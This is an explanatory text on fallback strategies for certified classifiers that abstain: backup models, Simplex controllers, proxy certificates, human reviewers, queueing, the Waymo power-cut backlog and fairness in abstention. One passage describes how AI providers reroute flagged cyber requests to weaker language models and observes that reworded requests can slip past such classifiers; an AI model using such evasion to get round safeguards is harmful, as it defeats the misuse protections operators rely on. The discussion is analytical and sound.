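Lorenz and colleagues describe both effects with two equations. Let *a* be the abstention rate, and let utility be any measure of how good the answers are, such as accuracy.

total utility = (1 − *a*) × model's utility + *a* × fallback's utility

total cost = model's cost + *a* × fallback's cost

The model's compute is not multiplied by 1 − *a* because the system runs the model and the certifier on every input, including those it declines.

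Suppose the model's utility is 0.95 and the fallback's is 0.70. At an abstention rate of 0.2, total utility is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.90. At a rate of 0.9, it is 0.725, only slightly better than using the fallback for everything. If the model costs 1 unit per input and the fallback 1,000, the same increase in abstention raises the average cost per input from 201 units to 901.

### Declined inputs are harder than average

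The utility equation is exact only if each utility is an average over the inputs that its component handles. Averages over a whole test set are easier to find, but they give the wrong total because certifiers tend to fail on difficult inputs.

In the invented example of 1,000 inputs from the first section, the model is right on 85% of all inputs, but on 95% of the 630 it answers and only 68% of the 370 it declines. Suppose a backup model is right on 70% of all inputs and 55% of the declined ones. Calculating total accuracy from the whole-set averages gives 0.63 × 0.85 + 0.37 × 0.70, or 79.5%. The correct figure is 0.63 × 0.952 + 0.37 × 0.55, or 80.3%. The averages understate the first model's accuracy on the inputs it answers and overstate the backup's accuracy on the ones it receives. These errors nearly cancel here, but they won't always.

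The utilities also change with the abstention rate. Lorenz and colleagues treat both as fixed when they describe total utility as falling linearly as *a* rises. A system that rarely abstains passes on only its hardest inputs, and the fallback does badly on them. If an attacker forces the system to abstain on ordinary inputs too, the fallback receives many easy ones and its average utility rises. A fallback utility of 0.70, measured on a whole test set, is therefore probably too high at *a* = 0.2 and more accurate at *a* = 0.9.

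### When a fallback is worth adding

Consider an operator who now releases the model's label every time and is thinking of adding a certifier and a fallback. Inputs that pass certification would get the same label as before, so only the declined ones matter. Let *m* be the model's accuracy on the declined inputs and *f* the fallback's accuracy on the same inputs. The change in overall accuracy is *a*(*f* − *m*). If λ is the accuracy that the operator would give up to save one unit of cost, the change pays when

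*a*(*f* − *m*) > λ × (certifier's cost + *a* × fallback's cost).

Dividing by *a* gives the break-even condition for each declined input:

*f* − *m* > λ × (fallback's cost + certifier's cost / *a*).

The certifier's cost weighs more heavily when *a* is small, because the system pays it on every input and few inputs benefit.

In the example, *f* is 55% and *m* is 68%, so on unattacked inputs the fallback model would lower overall accuracy from 85% to 80.3%, even if it cost nothing to run. Attacks can reverse this result, as in the earlier calculation with Chow's rule. The fallback does better once an attacker has altered more than about 19% of the declined inputs, if the main model always gets the altered inputs wrong and the fallback is still right on 55% of all declined inputs.

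If the same alterations also fool the fallback model, both models' accuracies fall in proportion and the fallback never helps. A less accurate fallback is useful only if it resists attacks that defeat the main model, and an operator can test this only with attacks aimed at both models together.

For a system that already abstains, the alternative to the fallback is giving no answer. In Chow's terms, a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and no answer has a loss of *c*. The fallback is worth adding when its error rate on declined inputs, plus the cost of running it, is below *c*. The backup model in the example has an error rate of 45%, so it is worse than no answer unless *c* is above 0.45.

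### Pairing an accurate model with a certified one

Highly accurate networks make poor main models in this arrangement, because certifiers can prove almost nothing about them. *Certify or Predict* (Mueller, Balunovic and Vechev, 2021) instead uses a small certified network for the inputs that are easy for it and falls back on an accurate network without certificates for the rest. The notes to the paper's code, eth-sri's *ACE*, advise against trying to certify the accurate network, since this is usually neither feasible nor successful.

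A selector chooses which network's prediction to use. It can be a third network or a rule based on entropy, which measures how evenly the certified network spreads its probability over the classes. When entropy is low, the certified network puts most of its probability on one class, so the selector uses its prediction.

On CIFAR-10 at an l-infinity radius of 2/255, the pair reached 90.1% clean accuracy and 27.5% certified accuracy. The best networks trained with interval bounds have about 80% clean and 64% certified accuracy. The pair's clean accuracy is about ten points higher, but its certified accuracy is less than half as high.

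In *Robust and Accurate*, Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2022) built a version for randomized smoothing. They paired a smoothed network (σ = 0.5) with an ordinary one and tested the pair on 500 ImageNet photographs. Raising the entropy threshold sends more photographs to the smoothed network.

| Entropy threshold | Sent to the smoothed network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy at l2 radius 0.5 | Certified accuracy at l2 radius 1.0 |
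|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0% | 83.4% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 45.0% | 80.0% | 32.6% | 28.2% |
| 0.2 | 63.8% | 75.4% | 41.2% | 35.8% |
| 0.3 | 78.0% | 68.8% | 44.4% | 39.2% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 57.2% | 48.8% | 42.2% |

The entropy rule gave 80.0% clean accuracy and 28.2% certified accuracy at radius 1.0, because the smoothed network's predictions are usually correct and certifiable when its entropy is low. Sending a random 45% of the photographs to the smoothed network would have given about 72% and 19%.

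Improvements in smoothed models have since reduced the need for a pair. The diffusion-based system described earlier reaches 74.4% clean accuracy and 52.4% certified accuracy at radius 1.0 without a second classifier, compared with 75.4% and 35.8% for the pair at a threshold of 0.2. Adding a second classifier to the newer system might improve its results further.

The system needs noisy votes on every photograph, even when the ordinary network answers, so the pair does not save computation. Predicting and certifying the 500 photographs took 23.8 hours on one RTX 2080 Ti graphics card, or nearly three minutes per photograph.

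### Why the selection needs a certificate too

A certificate for the smoothed network doesn't protect the pair of networks if an attacker can change which network labels the input. Suppose the smoothed network labels a photograph correctly and would keep that label under any change of length up to 0.82. A smaller change might raise the entropy above the threshold. The selector then passes the photograph to the ordinary network, which may mislabel it because of the same change.

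Horváth and colleagues therefore smooth the selector too, much as the method that chooses σ for each input does.

- If the vote clearly selects the smoothed network, the system returns that network's label with the smaller of the two radii.
- If the vote clearly selects the ordinary network, the system returns that network's label with a radius of zero.
- If the selection vote is too close, the system returns a label with a radius of zero if both networks agree on it, and otherwise abstains.

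With σ = 0.5, a lower bound of 95% on the label's vote share gives a radius of 0.82, and a lower bound of 80% on the selector's gives 0.42. The whole system has the smaller of the two radii, 0.42. The guarantee for the final label holds with the usual confidence of 99.9%. If the reported radius is zero, the user can see that the label has no guarantee.

Certifying the selection makes some certificates smaller. At a threshold of 0.1, the selector sends 45.0% of photographs to the smoothed network, but its choice is stable out to a radius of 1.0 for only 31.8%.

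Calling a backup model after a failed proof creates the same weakness. Suppose a system requires a certified radius of 1, and an input lies 1.2 from the nearest decision boundary, so an exact certifier succeeds. If an attacker moves the input 0.5 towards the boundary, the main model still gives the right label, but the certifier fails and the system releases the backup model's label, which may be wrong. To rule this out, the original input must lie at least 2 from the boundary, or the backup model must also give the right label throughout the perturbation set. Certified accuracy measured on the main model alone can therefore overstate the guaranteed accuracy of the whole system. On some inputs, the fallback makes the system easier to fool than the main model alone.

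### The Simplex architecture

Control engineers use a similar arrangement, the Simplex architecture, in which the fallback is the verified part. A simple controller takes over a machine when a more capable but unverified one is about to cause danger. Engineers first used the architecture to test new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update controllers during operation, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) notes that the unverified controller may be a neural network, complex software or a human pilot.

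The switch depends on whether the machine is in a recoverable state, which *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines as one from which the backup controller can keep the machine safe from then on. A car one metre from a wall at 70 km/h has not yet hit anything, but its state is unrecoverable because inertia prevents any controller from stopping it in time. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019) calls an action unrecoverable if, within one time step, it would lead to a state from which the backup controller can't guarantee safety. The system has to switch before it reaches such a state.

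For example, a car travels at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle, and its backup controller can brake at 5 m/s². Stopping takes 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres. If the system checks ten times a second and the primary controller can accelerate at up to 3 m/s², the car could cover about 2 metres before the next check and would then need 41.2 metres to stop. The backup controller must therefore take over when about 43.2 metres remain.

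Simplex needs no proof about the primary controller, because its guarantee depends on the backup controller and the switch. In the classifier systems described so far, the proof covers the main model's prediction, and the fallback is often an ordinary model without one. For a classifier, the nearest equivalent of a verified controller is a fixed safe action, such as refusing to publish a program that might be malware. Simplex also relies on knowing the machine's position and speed. If a neural network estimates these from camera images, an attack on that network could make the switch choose the wrong controller.

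Verifying the backup controller in advance can be difficult. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, prove that checks during operation can replace advance verification, which allows neural networks to serve as backup controllers. In one case study, such networks provably prevented collisions in groups of F-16 aircraft, although they sometimes issued unsafe commands.

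A safe fallback may still keep a vehicle from completing its task. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that work on runtime assurance has mostly dealt with avoiding collisions and staying on the road. It proposes also checking whether a command leaves the vehicle able to reach its checkpoints within its remaining budget. A car that stops safely whenever it is uncertain sacrifices what Lorenz and colleagues call availability.

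### A cheap check before an expensive one

The fallback can also be a second attempt at a proof. For example, a system might try fast linear bounds first and use slower branch and bound only when they fail. Either proof is enough, so the combination is sound if both certifiers are. For the SABR networks described earlier, branch and bound certified many more correct labels than linear bounds did, so it could recover many labels the system would otherwise withhold.

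If the fast check takes time *t*₁, the slow one takes *t*₂ and the fast check fails to settle a share *a* of inputs, the average time per input is *t*₁ + *a* × *t*₂. This is less than running the slow check every time whenever *t*₁/*t*₂ < 1 − *a*. A fast check that takes a thousandth as long as the slow one saves time if it settles more than one input in a thousand. However, the speedup cannot exceed 1/*a*. If the fast check fails to settle half of the inputs, the system runs at most twice as fast as it would with the slow check alone.

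Zargarbashi and colleagues use this order for randomized smoothing, but their lower-compute check, which they call a proxy certificate, can pass unstable predictions. They limit how often this happens by calibrating the check on sample inputs.

1. The operator collects a few hundred unlabelled inputs like those the system will receive, and runs full smoothing once on each to see which predictions it certifies.
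2. The operator adds random noise to each sample and records the score that the base model gives to the predicted label.
3. The operator sets the lowest score threshold at which the proxy would rarely approve a sample that full smoothing did not certify.
4. In use, a vote of 50 noisy copies picks the label. The proxy then runs the model on one more noisy copy and approves the label if its score is above the threshold. Otherwise the system abstains or runs full smoothing.

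The calibration samples are unaltered, but an attacker may alter the inputs in use, so the method replaces the permitted rate α with a stricter one, Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) − *r*/σ). This formula follows from the limit on how fast a smoothed vote can change. With α = 5%, *r* = 0.14 and σ = 0.5, the stricter rate is 2.7%. With 500 calibration samples, the proxy may then approve at most 12 that full smoothing did not certify.

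These are the results on ImageNet for the same radius and noise level.

| Method | Model runs per image | Certified or approved | Guarantee |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Full smoothing | 2,000 | 70.1% | For each image |
| Proxy, then full smoothing on rejection | 829 | 72.4% | On average |
| Proxy alone | 51 | 56.1% | On average |

The figure of 829 follows from the cost equation. The label takes 50 runs, the proxy takes one, and the remaining 1,950 runs of full smoothing are needed for the 39.9% of images that the proxy rejects. (An approval rate of 56.1% would imply 43.9% rejected and about 907 runs, so the two figures probably come from different calibrations.)

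The saving shrinks as the required radius grows. At a radius of 0.25, the proxy rejected 50.9% of images and the average was 1,042 runs. At 0.5, it rejected 75.0% and the average rose to 1,512. At that radius, the betting method described earlier may be the better choice, since it needed about a third as many runs and keeps the guarantee for each input. The comparison is rough because the betting method's result was for CIFAR-10.

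### From a pointwise to a marginal guarantee

Full smoothing gives a pointwise guarantee, which limits the chance of a false certificate for each input, while the proxy's marginal guarantee limits the average over many future inputs. Even if an attacker alters every input within the radius, the expected share that the proxy approves despite a changed label is at most 5%, which is fifty times the usual 0.1% limit for full smoothing.

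Running full smoothing on the inputs the proxy rejects does not restore the pointwise guarantee, because the inputs it approves are not rechecked. In the table, the combined method approved 2.29 percentage points more images than full smoothing alone, and the proxy's measured error rate was also 2.29%. All of the apparent gain therefore consists of predictions that full smoothing would not have certified. Some of these may be stable, since smoothing can fail to certify a stable prediction, but the system has not proved that they are.

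An average can also hide large differences between inputs. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.12, full smoothing had not certified about 6% of the predictions that the proxy approved. For pictures of cats and deer, the figure was about 12%. These false approvals were most common just above the score threshold, where they made up about one in ten test images, and very rare among images with the highest scores. An operator could set a separate threshold for each class, but that takes more calibration data.

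The guarantee also assumes that the attacker can alter inputs but cannot choose which ones arrive. People who submit their own files can choose the kinds of picture that the proxy gets wrong most often. They may also be able to submit the same picture repeatedly. Each attempt uses fresh noise, so if the proxy approves a particular altered picture with probability 5%, at least one of 20 attempts succeeds with probability 64%.

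Zargarbashi and colleagues suggest using the proxy where a limited error rate is tolerable, for example to audit large datasets or to decide which requests to an online service need the full certificate. It suits those uses well, but it is a poor substitute for a certificate where a single failure chosen by an attacker does serious harm.

### Rerouting requests to a weaker language model

Companies that offer language models also pass some requests to a second model, but they do so to keep dangerous capabilities from people who might misuse them. The fallback is therefore deliberately less capable.

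OpenAI's *trusted access for cyber* describes automated classifiers that look for signs of suspicious cyber activity in requests to GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. According to *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, an April 2026 blog post, the system sent flagged requests to GPT-5.2, which was less capable at cybersecurity, and notified the user. After repeated flags, it could reroute all of an account's requests until the user obtained trusted access or the restriction ended. For some later models, OpenAI describes extra safety checks that can delay an answer. The user can wait for the checks or retry with a faster model that may handle complex requests less well.

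Ready (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes Anthropic's documentation for Claude Fable 5. According to the documentation, the safeguards for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model are visible to users, but those against building competing frontier models are not. The invisible safeguards make Fable 5 less effective, by methods such as altering the prompt, instead of falling back to another model. Ready objects that a developer who gets a poor answer can't tell whether the model was confused or a safeguard intervened. A visible fallback at least lets the user seek help elsewhere or appeal.

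The main harm to legitimate users comes from wrongly flagged requests. OpenAI acknowledges that its measures may affect developers and security professionals while it adjusts its classifiers. Ready reports Anthropic's estimate that the invisible safeguards affect 0.03% of developers, but that figure counts everyone affected, so it isn't a rate of wrong flags. If misuse is rare, most of the requests that even an accurate classifier flags can be legitimate. For example, if one request in 1,000 is malicious, and the classifier flags 90% of malicious requests and 1% of legitimate ones, about 92% of the flagged requests are legitimate.

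Rerouting of this kind carries no certificate, because no theorem limits how an attacker could reword a request to avoid detection. The system uses the stronger model unless a classifier flags the request, so an attack that the classifier misses reaches the model the company wanted to protect. A certifying system instead uses its fallback whenever it cannot prove that a prediction is stable.

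## Falling back on human review

People can often recognise inputs that a certifier cannot certify. For example, most drivers can read a dirty speed limit sign at a glance. But a reviewer handles one case at a time, and the operator has to hire and train enough reviewers before the cases arrive.

### Staffing

The review work that arrives each hour, in reviewer-hours, is

decisions per hour × abstention rate × minutes per case / 60.

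If a system makes 10,000 decisions an hour and abstains on 3% of them, reviewers receive 300 cases an hour. At two minutes a case, these take 10 reviewer-hours. An abstention rate of 30% raises this to 3,000 cases and 100 reviewer-hours. Staffing the reviews around the clock takes 30 eight-hour shifts a day at the lower rate and 300 at the higher, before allowing for breaks and holidays.

Current certifiers are closer to the second case. The SABR network in the earlier deployment example declined between 1,785 and 3,589 of 10,000 unaltered images, which would occupy 60 to 120 reviewers at two minutes each. People can recognise these small, simple images in less than two minutes, but certifiers succeed even less often on more difficult image sets.

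### Delay before staff are fully occupied

Staffing costs rise in proportion to the abstention rate, but waiting times rise much faster. In the simplest queueing model, cases arrive independently at random times, and review times vary randomly around an average *s* (following an exponential distribution). If a single reviewer is busy for a share ρ of the time, a case waits on average

*s* × ρ / (1 − ρ)

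before its review starts. With *s* = 2 minutes, the average wait is 2 minutes when the reviewer is busy half the time, 8 minutes at 80%, 18 minutes at 90% and 38 minutes at 95%. At 99% it is over three hours.

The wait grows because reviewers cannot save idle time for later. A reviewer with nothing to do at 10:00 cannot use those minutes on the five cases that arrive together at 10:20. The busier reviewers are on average, the less idle time they have to catch up.

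A shared queue helps because any free reviewer can take the next case. The table applies the same model to a team that receives 300 cases an hour.

| Reviewers | Share of time busy | Average wait |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 100% | grows without limit |
| 11 | 91% | 82 seconds |
| 12 | 83% | 27 seconds |
| 13 | 77% | 11 seconds |

A single reviewer who was busy 91% of the time would keep cases waiting for 20 minutes on average. The team of 11 keeps the average wait to 82 seconds at an abstention rate of 3%, but the wait rises to more than five minutes if the rate reaches 3.2%. At 3.3%, the work equals the team's full capacity and the queue grows without limit.

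### Abstentions that arrive together

Abstentions often have a common cause, although the model treats them as independent. Fog, a dirty lens or a new type of camera can degrade thousands of pictures at once, and a certifier may then abstain on many that it would normally certify.

Suppose the abstention rate is 1.8% for 23 hours of the day and 30% for one foggy hour. The daily average is still 3%, but 3,000 cases arrive during the foggy hour and the 11 reviewers can handle only 330 an hour, so 2,670 are still waiting at the end. The last of them waits about eight hours. Afterwards, 180 cases arrive each hour, so the team reduces the backlog by 150 an hour and takes almost 18 hours to clear it.

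Doubling the team to 22 cuts the time to clear the backlog to about five hours, but leaves half the staff with little to do on most days. Operators also need a way to reduce the number of cases during a surge, or a safe default action while cases wait. An attacker could cause such a surge deliberately.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco, where Waymo operates driverless taxis. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. They act without a robustness proof, but occasionally request confirmation from a person when they are unsure. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but "a concentrated spike" in requests created a backlog.

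In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates its passenger service, Waymo (2026) reported that some signals were out by noon without causing notable problems. At about 5 p.m., requests began to rise well above their usual volume, and answers took longer. Some cars waited at intersections and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

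Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of Waymo's cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which, under the regulator's definition, a car could not proceed without outside assistance. Waymo points out that the total includes stops with other causes, such as traffic, and that nobody can tell without expert review whether each car needed help. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of the stops, and staff or others had to retrieve it after the rest.

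*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes the consequences. San Francisco's agencies identified 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Most reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended service. A stationary car held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold.

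The city held a hearing on 2 March 2026. *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, a summary by the county's transport authority (SFCTA), reports that Waymo apologised and blamed the slow hotline, too, on the surge in requests. The people responsible for clearing stuck cars were therefore hard to reach when the remote staff had fallen behind. The summary also describes over 1,500 robotaxis as stalled, apparently counting stops as cars.

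At the hearing, Waymo declined to give its ratio of remote operators to cars. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives worldwide figures for 17 February: about 70 agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000, or one for every 43 cars. If each request took two minutes, 70 agents could answer 2,100 an hour. The 7,000 crossings averaged about 600 an hour over the 12 hours from noon to midnight, and only some of them led to a request. The agents also serve other cities, and staffing in December may have differed, but the comparison suggests that a daily average reveals little about the peak.

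A standard queueing model also leaves out how one delay can cause another. A car waiting for help blocks the road, and the cars behind it may then need help too. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free particular cars first. Treating each request as independent makes it difficult to prioritize those cars.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety quoted by Fortune (2025), saw the episode as an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Waymo has since added alerts for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also mark an area as having a power cut, so that cars there send fewer requests. This reduces the load by relying more on the cars' own decisions, which is reasonable only if those decisions are usually right.

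These accounts come from the company and the city, not from an independent investigation. According to an August 2026 letter from the CPUC (2026), its staff had asked Waymo for more information, and the company's reply in May covered procedures for rider safety during operational disruptions.

### How accurate reviewers are on declined cases

The cases a system declines may be easy or hard for people. A certifier with loose bounds may fail to certify a clear picture that a reviewer will label correctly in seconds, while other declined pictures are ambiguous to everyone. A reviewer's average accuracy over all cases is therefore a poor guide to their accuracy on the declined ones, as it was for a backup model.

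People may also fail to notice when a case is beyond them. The Hebrew news article *80% Confidence, Only 37% Success* (Guetta, 2026) reports a study by the University of Haifa, the Technion and Rambam hospital in which professionals correctly diagnosed only about 37% of difficult X-rays but remained very confident. A system that relies on reviewers to say when they are unsure would miss many of these errors.

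A reviewer can also overrule a machine that was behaving correctly. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US transport safety investigator NTSB, describes how an empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights and extended stop arms in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. The car's system sent a remote agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out, without a crash.

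Waymo describes such answers as advice that the car can reject. Every company that Senator Markey's office questioned about remote assistance said its cars would ignore dangerous advice, but the office cites the NTSB's investigation as a reason to doubt this. In the Austin case, the car would have been safer if it had stayed where it was until the bus withdrew its stop arms.

A human decision has no robustness certificate, because nobody can prove how a person would label every picture in a perturbation set. People are a sensible fallback against changes too small for them to notice, but this is based on observation rather than proof. So if an attacker makes the system abstain, no guarantee covers the reviewer's label.

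### Medical tests of abstention

Some of the clearest figures on how much error abstention removes and how much work it returns to doctors come from medical imaging. These systems abstain when the model is uncertain and do not use a certifier. The studies below mostly measure the model's accuracy on the cases it does not refer to doctors.

Aperstein, Tzahar and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-pathology Chest X-ray Classification with Rejection Mechanisms*, trained a network to detect four conditions, including an enlarged heart and fluid around the lungs. The network abstains when the estimated probability of a condition is close to one half. Abstaining had mixed effects on AUC, the probability that the network gives a random image with the condition a higher score than a random image without it. On one set of X-rays, from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), abstaining on 25% to 46%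 of predictions improved AUC for one condition and reduced it for the other three. For consolidation, a filling of the lung's air spaces, AUC fell from 73.3% to 68.0% when the network abstained on 43% of predictions.

A later version has better results. *Selective Multipathology Chest X-Ray Classification via Rejection Mechanisms* (ApartsinProjects, 2026), the notes to a revised manuscript from June, reports balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on images with and without a condition. On 11,212 NIH images, it rose by 0.04 to 0.09 for all four conditions when the system declined 30% of predictions. *AI Refuses Unclear Chest X-Rays to Cut Errors* (Yesil, 2026) summarises the version published in *Scientific Reports* and gives gains of 0.07 to 0.09, or 25% to 36% less balanced error. These figures imply a balanced error of very roughly a quarter before abstention, so a substantial share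 of the predictions the system keeps are still wrong.

Two other studies had very different abstention rates.

| Task | Sent back | Error on kept cases, before → after |
|---|---:|---:|
| Chest X-rays, NIH images, published version | 30% | 25–36% lower (balanced error) |
| Brain tumours on MRI scans | 1.8% | 3.40% → 2.24% |
| Gastrointestinal endoscopy, after a shift in image resolution | 75% | 31.7% → 14.8% |

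How much abstention improves accuracy depends on how well reviewers label the images the system declines. In *Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction in Brain-Tumour MRI Classification*, the model classified 966 of 1,000 images correctly. The system declined 18 images, of which the model had got 12 wrong and 6 right. If reviewers label a share *h* of the 18 correctly, the total number of right answers is 960 + 18*h*. Abstention therefore helps only if *h* exceeds one third, and even perfect reviewers would raise accuracy only from 96.6% to 97.8%. At the 37% accuracy that Guetta reports for difficult X-rays, which are a different task from brain scans, the gain would be less than one image in 1,000.

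In *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains*, most of the improvement came from recognising healthy images. Among the 25% of cases that the system kept, it correctly passed 98.5% of the normal ones but found only 61.1% of the abnormal ones, so a hospital that accepted those answers without review would miss almost four in ten of the abnormalities. The study recommends expert review for the other 75%, which contain most of the remaining abnormalities.

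### The influence of the machine's suggestion

An operator has to decide whether to show reviewers the model's uncertified label. Showing it may save time, but reviewers may accept it too readily, a tendency called automation bias.

Suppose reviewers working alone are right on 90% of the inputs the model declines to classify, while the model's withheld labels are right on 68%. If reviewers see the label and accept it without checking in 30% of cases, their accuracy falls to 0.7 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.68, or about 83%. If an attacker has altered the inputs so that the label is always wrong, their accuracy falls to 63%. Reviewers should therefore probably record their own answer before they see the model's, at least where attacks are likely.

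A mammography study presented at a radiology conference in late 2026 tried a different remedy by telling radiologists when to trust the software's predictions (Hall, 2026, *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias in Screening Mammogram Interpretation?*). Standard software gives each mammogram a score for the likelihood of cancer. The new system also sorts its predictions into reliable positives, reliable negatives and uncertain cases, and advises radiologists to rely on their own assessment of the uncertain ones.

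| Reading method | Cancers found (sensitivity) | Negative readings that were right |
|---|---:|---:|
| Radiologist alone | 61.7% | 66.4% |
| With standard AI | 73.3% | 71.1% |
| With AI that flags uncertainty | 95.0% | 94.6% |

The summary at the top of Hall's article gives 93% for the last sensitivity figure. The article does not state how many readers or mammograms the study used, or how many cases fell in the uncertain zone, so it is unclear from the article how much of the reading the radiologists did without the machine's help. Specificity (the share of healthy cases read as healthy) and AUC did not differ significantly. A rise of 33 points in sensitivity with unchanged specificity would normally raise AUC too, so the study may have been too small to detect the change. Manisha Bahl, one of the researchers, calls for larger studies.

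The test set must also have contained a far higher proportion of cancers than ordinary screening. Fewer than one woman in a hundred has cancer at a routine screening, so even a reader who called every mammogram clear would be right more than 99% of the time. The radiologists' unaided negative readings were right only 66.4% of the time. Readers who expect to find cancer often may be more alert than those who search all day and rarely find any.

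Reviewing uncertified predictions is likely to be monotonous. If 99% of the withheld labels are right, a reviewer who handles 240 cases in an eight-hour shift will see only two or three wrong ones. A reviewer who approved every label without looking would still be 99% accurate, so an operator could not detect inattention from overall accuracy. The operator can mix in test cases with known wrong labels and measure how many the reviewer catches. Twelve test cases per shift would add 5% to the workload.

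### Learning to defer

A system that abstains whenever the model is unsure ignores how good the reviewer is. Learning to defer trains the model to pass on the inputs that a person is more likely to get right. If the model's top label is right with probability *p(x)*, the person is right with probability *h(x)*, and a review costs *c* on a scale where an error costs 1, the best rule is to defer when

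*h(x)* − *c* > *p(x)*.

Chow's rule is the special case of learning to defer in which the person is equally accurate on every input. The invented example below compares the two, with a threshold of 0.80 for Chow's rule and a review cost of 0.05 for learning to defer.

| Input | Model right | Person right | Chow's rule | Learning to defer |
|---|---:|---:|---|---|
| Faded sign in thick fog | 60% | 55% | abstains | answers |
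| Clear sign with an unusual sticker | 85% | 99% | answers | defers |
| Clean, ordinary sign | 99% | 99% | answers | answers |

Training requires examples with both the true label and a person's answer. One common method gives the network an extra "defer" output, so that its probabilities for the classes and for deferring add up to 1. The loss for each example is

−log(probability of the right class) − *m* × log(probability of deferring),

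where *m* is 1 if the person answered correctly and 0 otherwise. With enough data and a flexible enough network, the lowest average loss occurs when the class outputs are proportional to the probability that each class is right, and the defer output is proportional, by the same factor, to the probability that the person is right. The defer output is then the largest exactly when the person is more likely to be right than the model's best label. This version leaves out the cost of review, which developers can add by requiring a larger lead before the system defers.

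Training the two decisions together also lets a small network specialize in the inputs that people find difficult. But the training data reflect particular reviewers working at a particular pace. New staff, or the same staff at the end of a long shift, may make different mistakes.

Learning to defer does not replace a certifier. In the foggy example, it would release a label because the person is even less reliable than the model, although no proof supports that label. An attacker could also alter an input to lower the defer output. To keep its guarantee, a system may use the learned rule to send more inputs to people, but must not use it to release a label that failed certification.

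### Limited reviewer time

If reviewers can handle only a fixed number of cases, the operator should send them those with the largest *h(x)* − *p(x)*, the reviewer's probability of being right minus the model's. Suppose 600 cases are waiting and reviewers have time for 150. The reviewer's advantage is 40 percentage points in 100 of the cases, 20 points in 200 and 5 points in 300. Reviewing 150 cases at random prevents about 24 errors on average, while reviewing all 100 cases in the first group and 50 in the second prevents an average of 50 errors. If some cases take longer than others, the operator should rank them by advantage per minute of review.

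A system that receives cases one by one cannot rank them all in advance. It can instead raise the review cost *c* in the deferral rule as the queue grows and lower it when reviewers are free. During a surge, only cases where human review has a large advantage then go to a person.

*Calibrated early-warning models with fairness auditing and selective prediction for course withdrawal risk* compares two policies for identifying students likely to drop out of a course. The model can abstain when its confidence is below a threshold, which avoids uncertain decisions, or it can flag a fixed percentage of students with the highest predicted risk, which keeps the workload constant. Flagging a fixed percentage suits a college with only a few advisers, but it can flag low-risk students in a term when few are at risk and miss some high-risk students when many are.

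Ranking also doesn't determine what happens to the other 450 cases in the example. With learning to defer, the system would normally release the model's labels for them. A system that must release only certified labels can't do that, so if there are too few reviewers, it has to make those cases wait or apply its default action instead of giving an answer.

### Unequal abstention across groups

Abstention can raise a system's overall accuracy while widening the gap between groups of people. This happens when a model has low confidence in its wrong answers about one group but high confidence in its wrong answers about another. In this invented example, 900 people belong to group A and 100 to group B.

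| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Accuracy without abstention | 90.0% | 80.0% | 89.0% |
| Abstention rate | 10.0% | 20.0% | 11.0% |
| Wrong labels withheld | 70 of 90 | 4 of 20 | 74 of 110 |
| Accuracy on answered inputs | 97.5% | 80.0% | 96.0% |

The system declines to answer about people in group B twice as often as people in group A, but its answers about group B are no more accurate than before. The accuracy gap between the groups grows from 10 points to 17.5, and human review does not close it. If reviewers are right on 95% of the declined cases, the final accuracy is 97.3% for group A and 83.0% for group B, a gap of more than 14 points. Most of the errors about group B are in answers that no reviewer sees. People in group B also have to wait for a reviewer more often.

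*Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work by Jones and colleagues, which found that abstention harmed some demographic groups even where it improved overall accuracy. Certifiers could have a similar effect if a model has smaller margins on groups that are rare in its training data. Overall certified accuracy would not show this, so operators should report certified accuracy and abstention rates for each group separately.

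Some proposed remedies change the training loss to account for each group's performance, or add a fairness constraint to the choice of which inputs to decline. IFAC, a method by Lenders and colleagues, instead declines predictions that look unfair and gives reviewers the reason.

1. It searches validation data for rules that suggest discrimination. For example, a model might predict a low income for 90% of Black people with a master's degree but for only 40% of other people with the same degree.
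2. If a new case falls under such a rule, IFAC compares the outcomes of similar people inside and outside a reference group, such as white men. A large difference marks the prediction as unfair.
3. It keeps predictions that seem fair and confident, and declines those that seem fair but uncertain.
4. It declines unfair predictions if the model is confident, and reverses them if the model is uncertain.

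Lenders and colleagues report that IFAC, a system that can decline to make a prediction, reduces the differences between groups in error rates and in the share of favourable decisions, measured on the predictions it does make. For the cases it declines, fairness depends on the human reviewers. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight for high-risk uses but, as Lenders and colleagues observe, gives little detail on how it should work. IFAC's explanations could help reviewers, who would otherwise see only that the system had declined a case.

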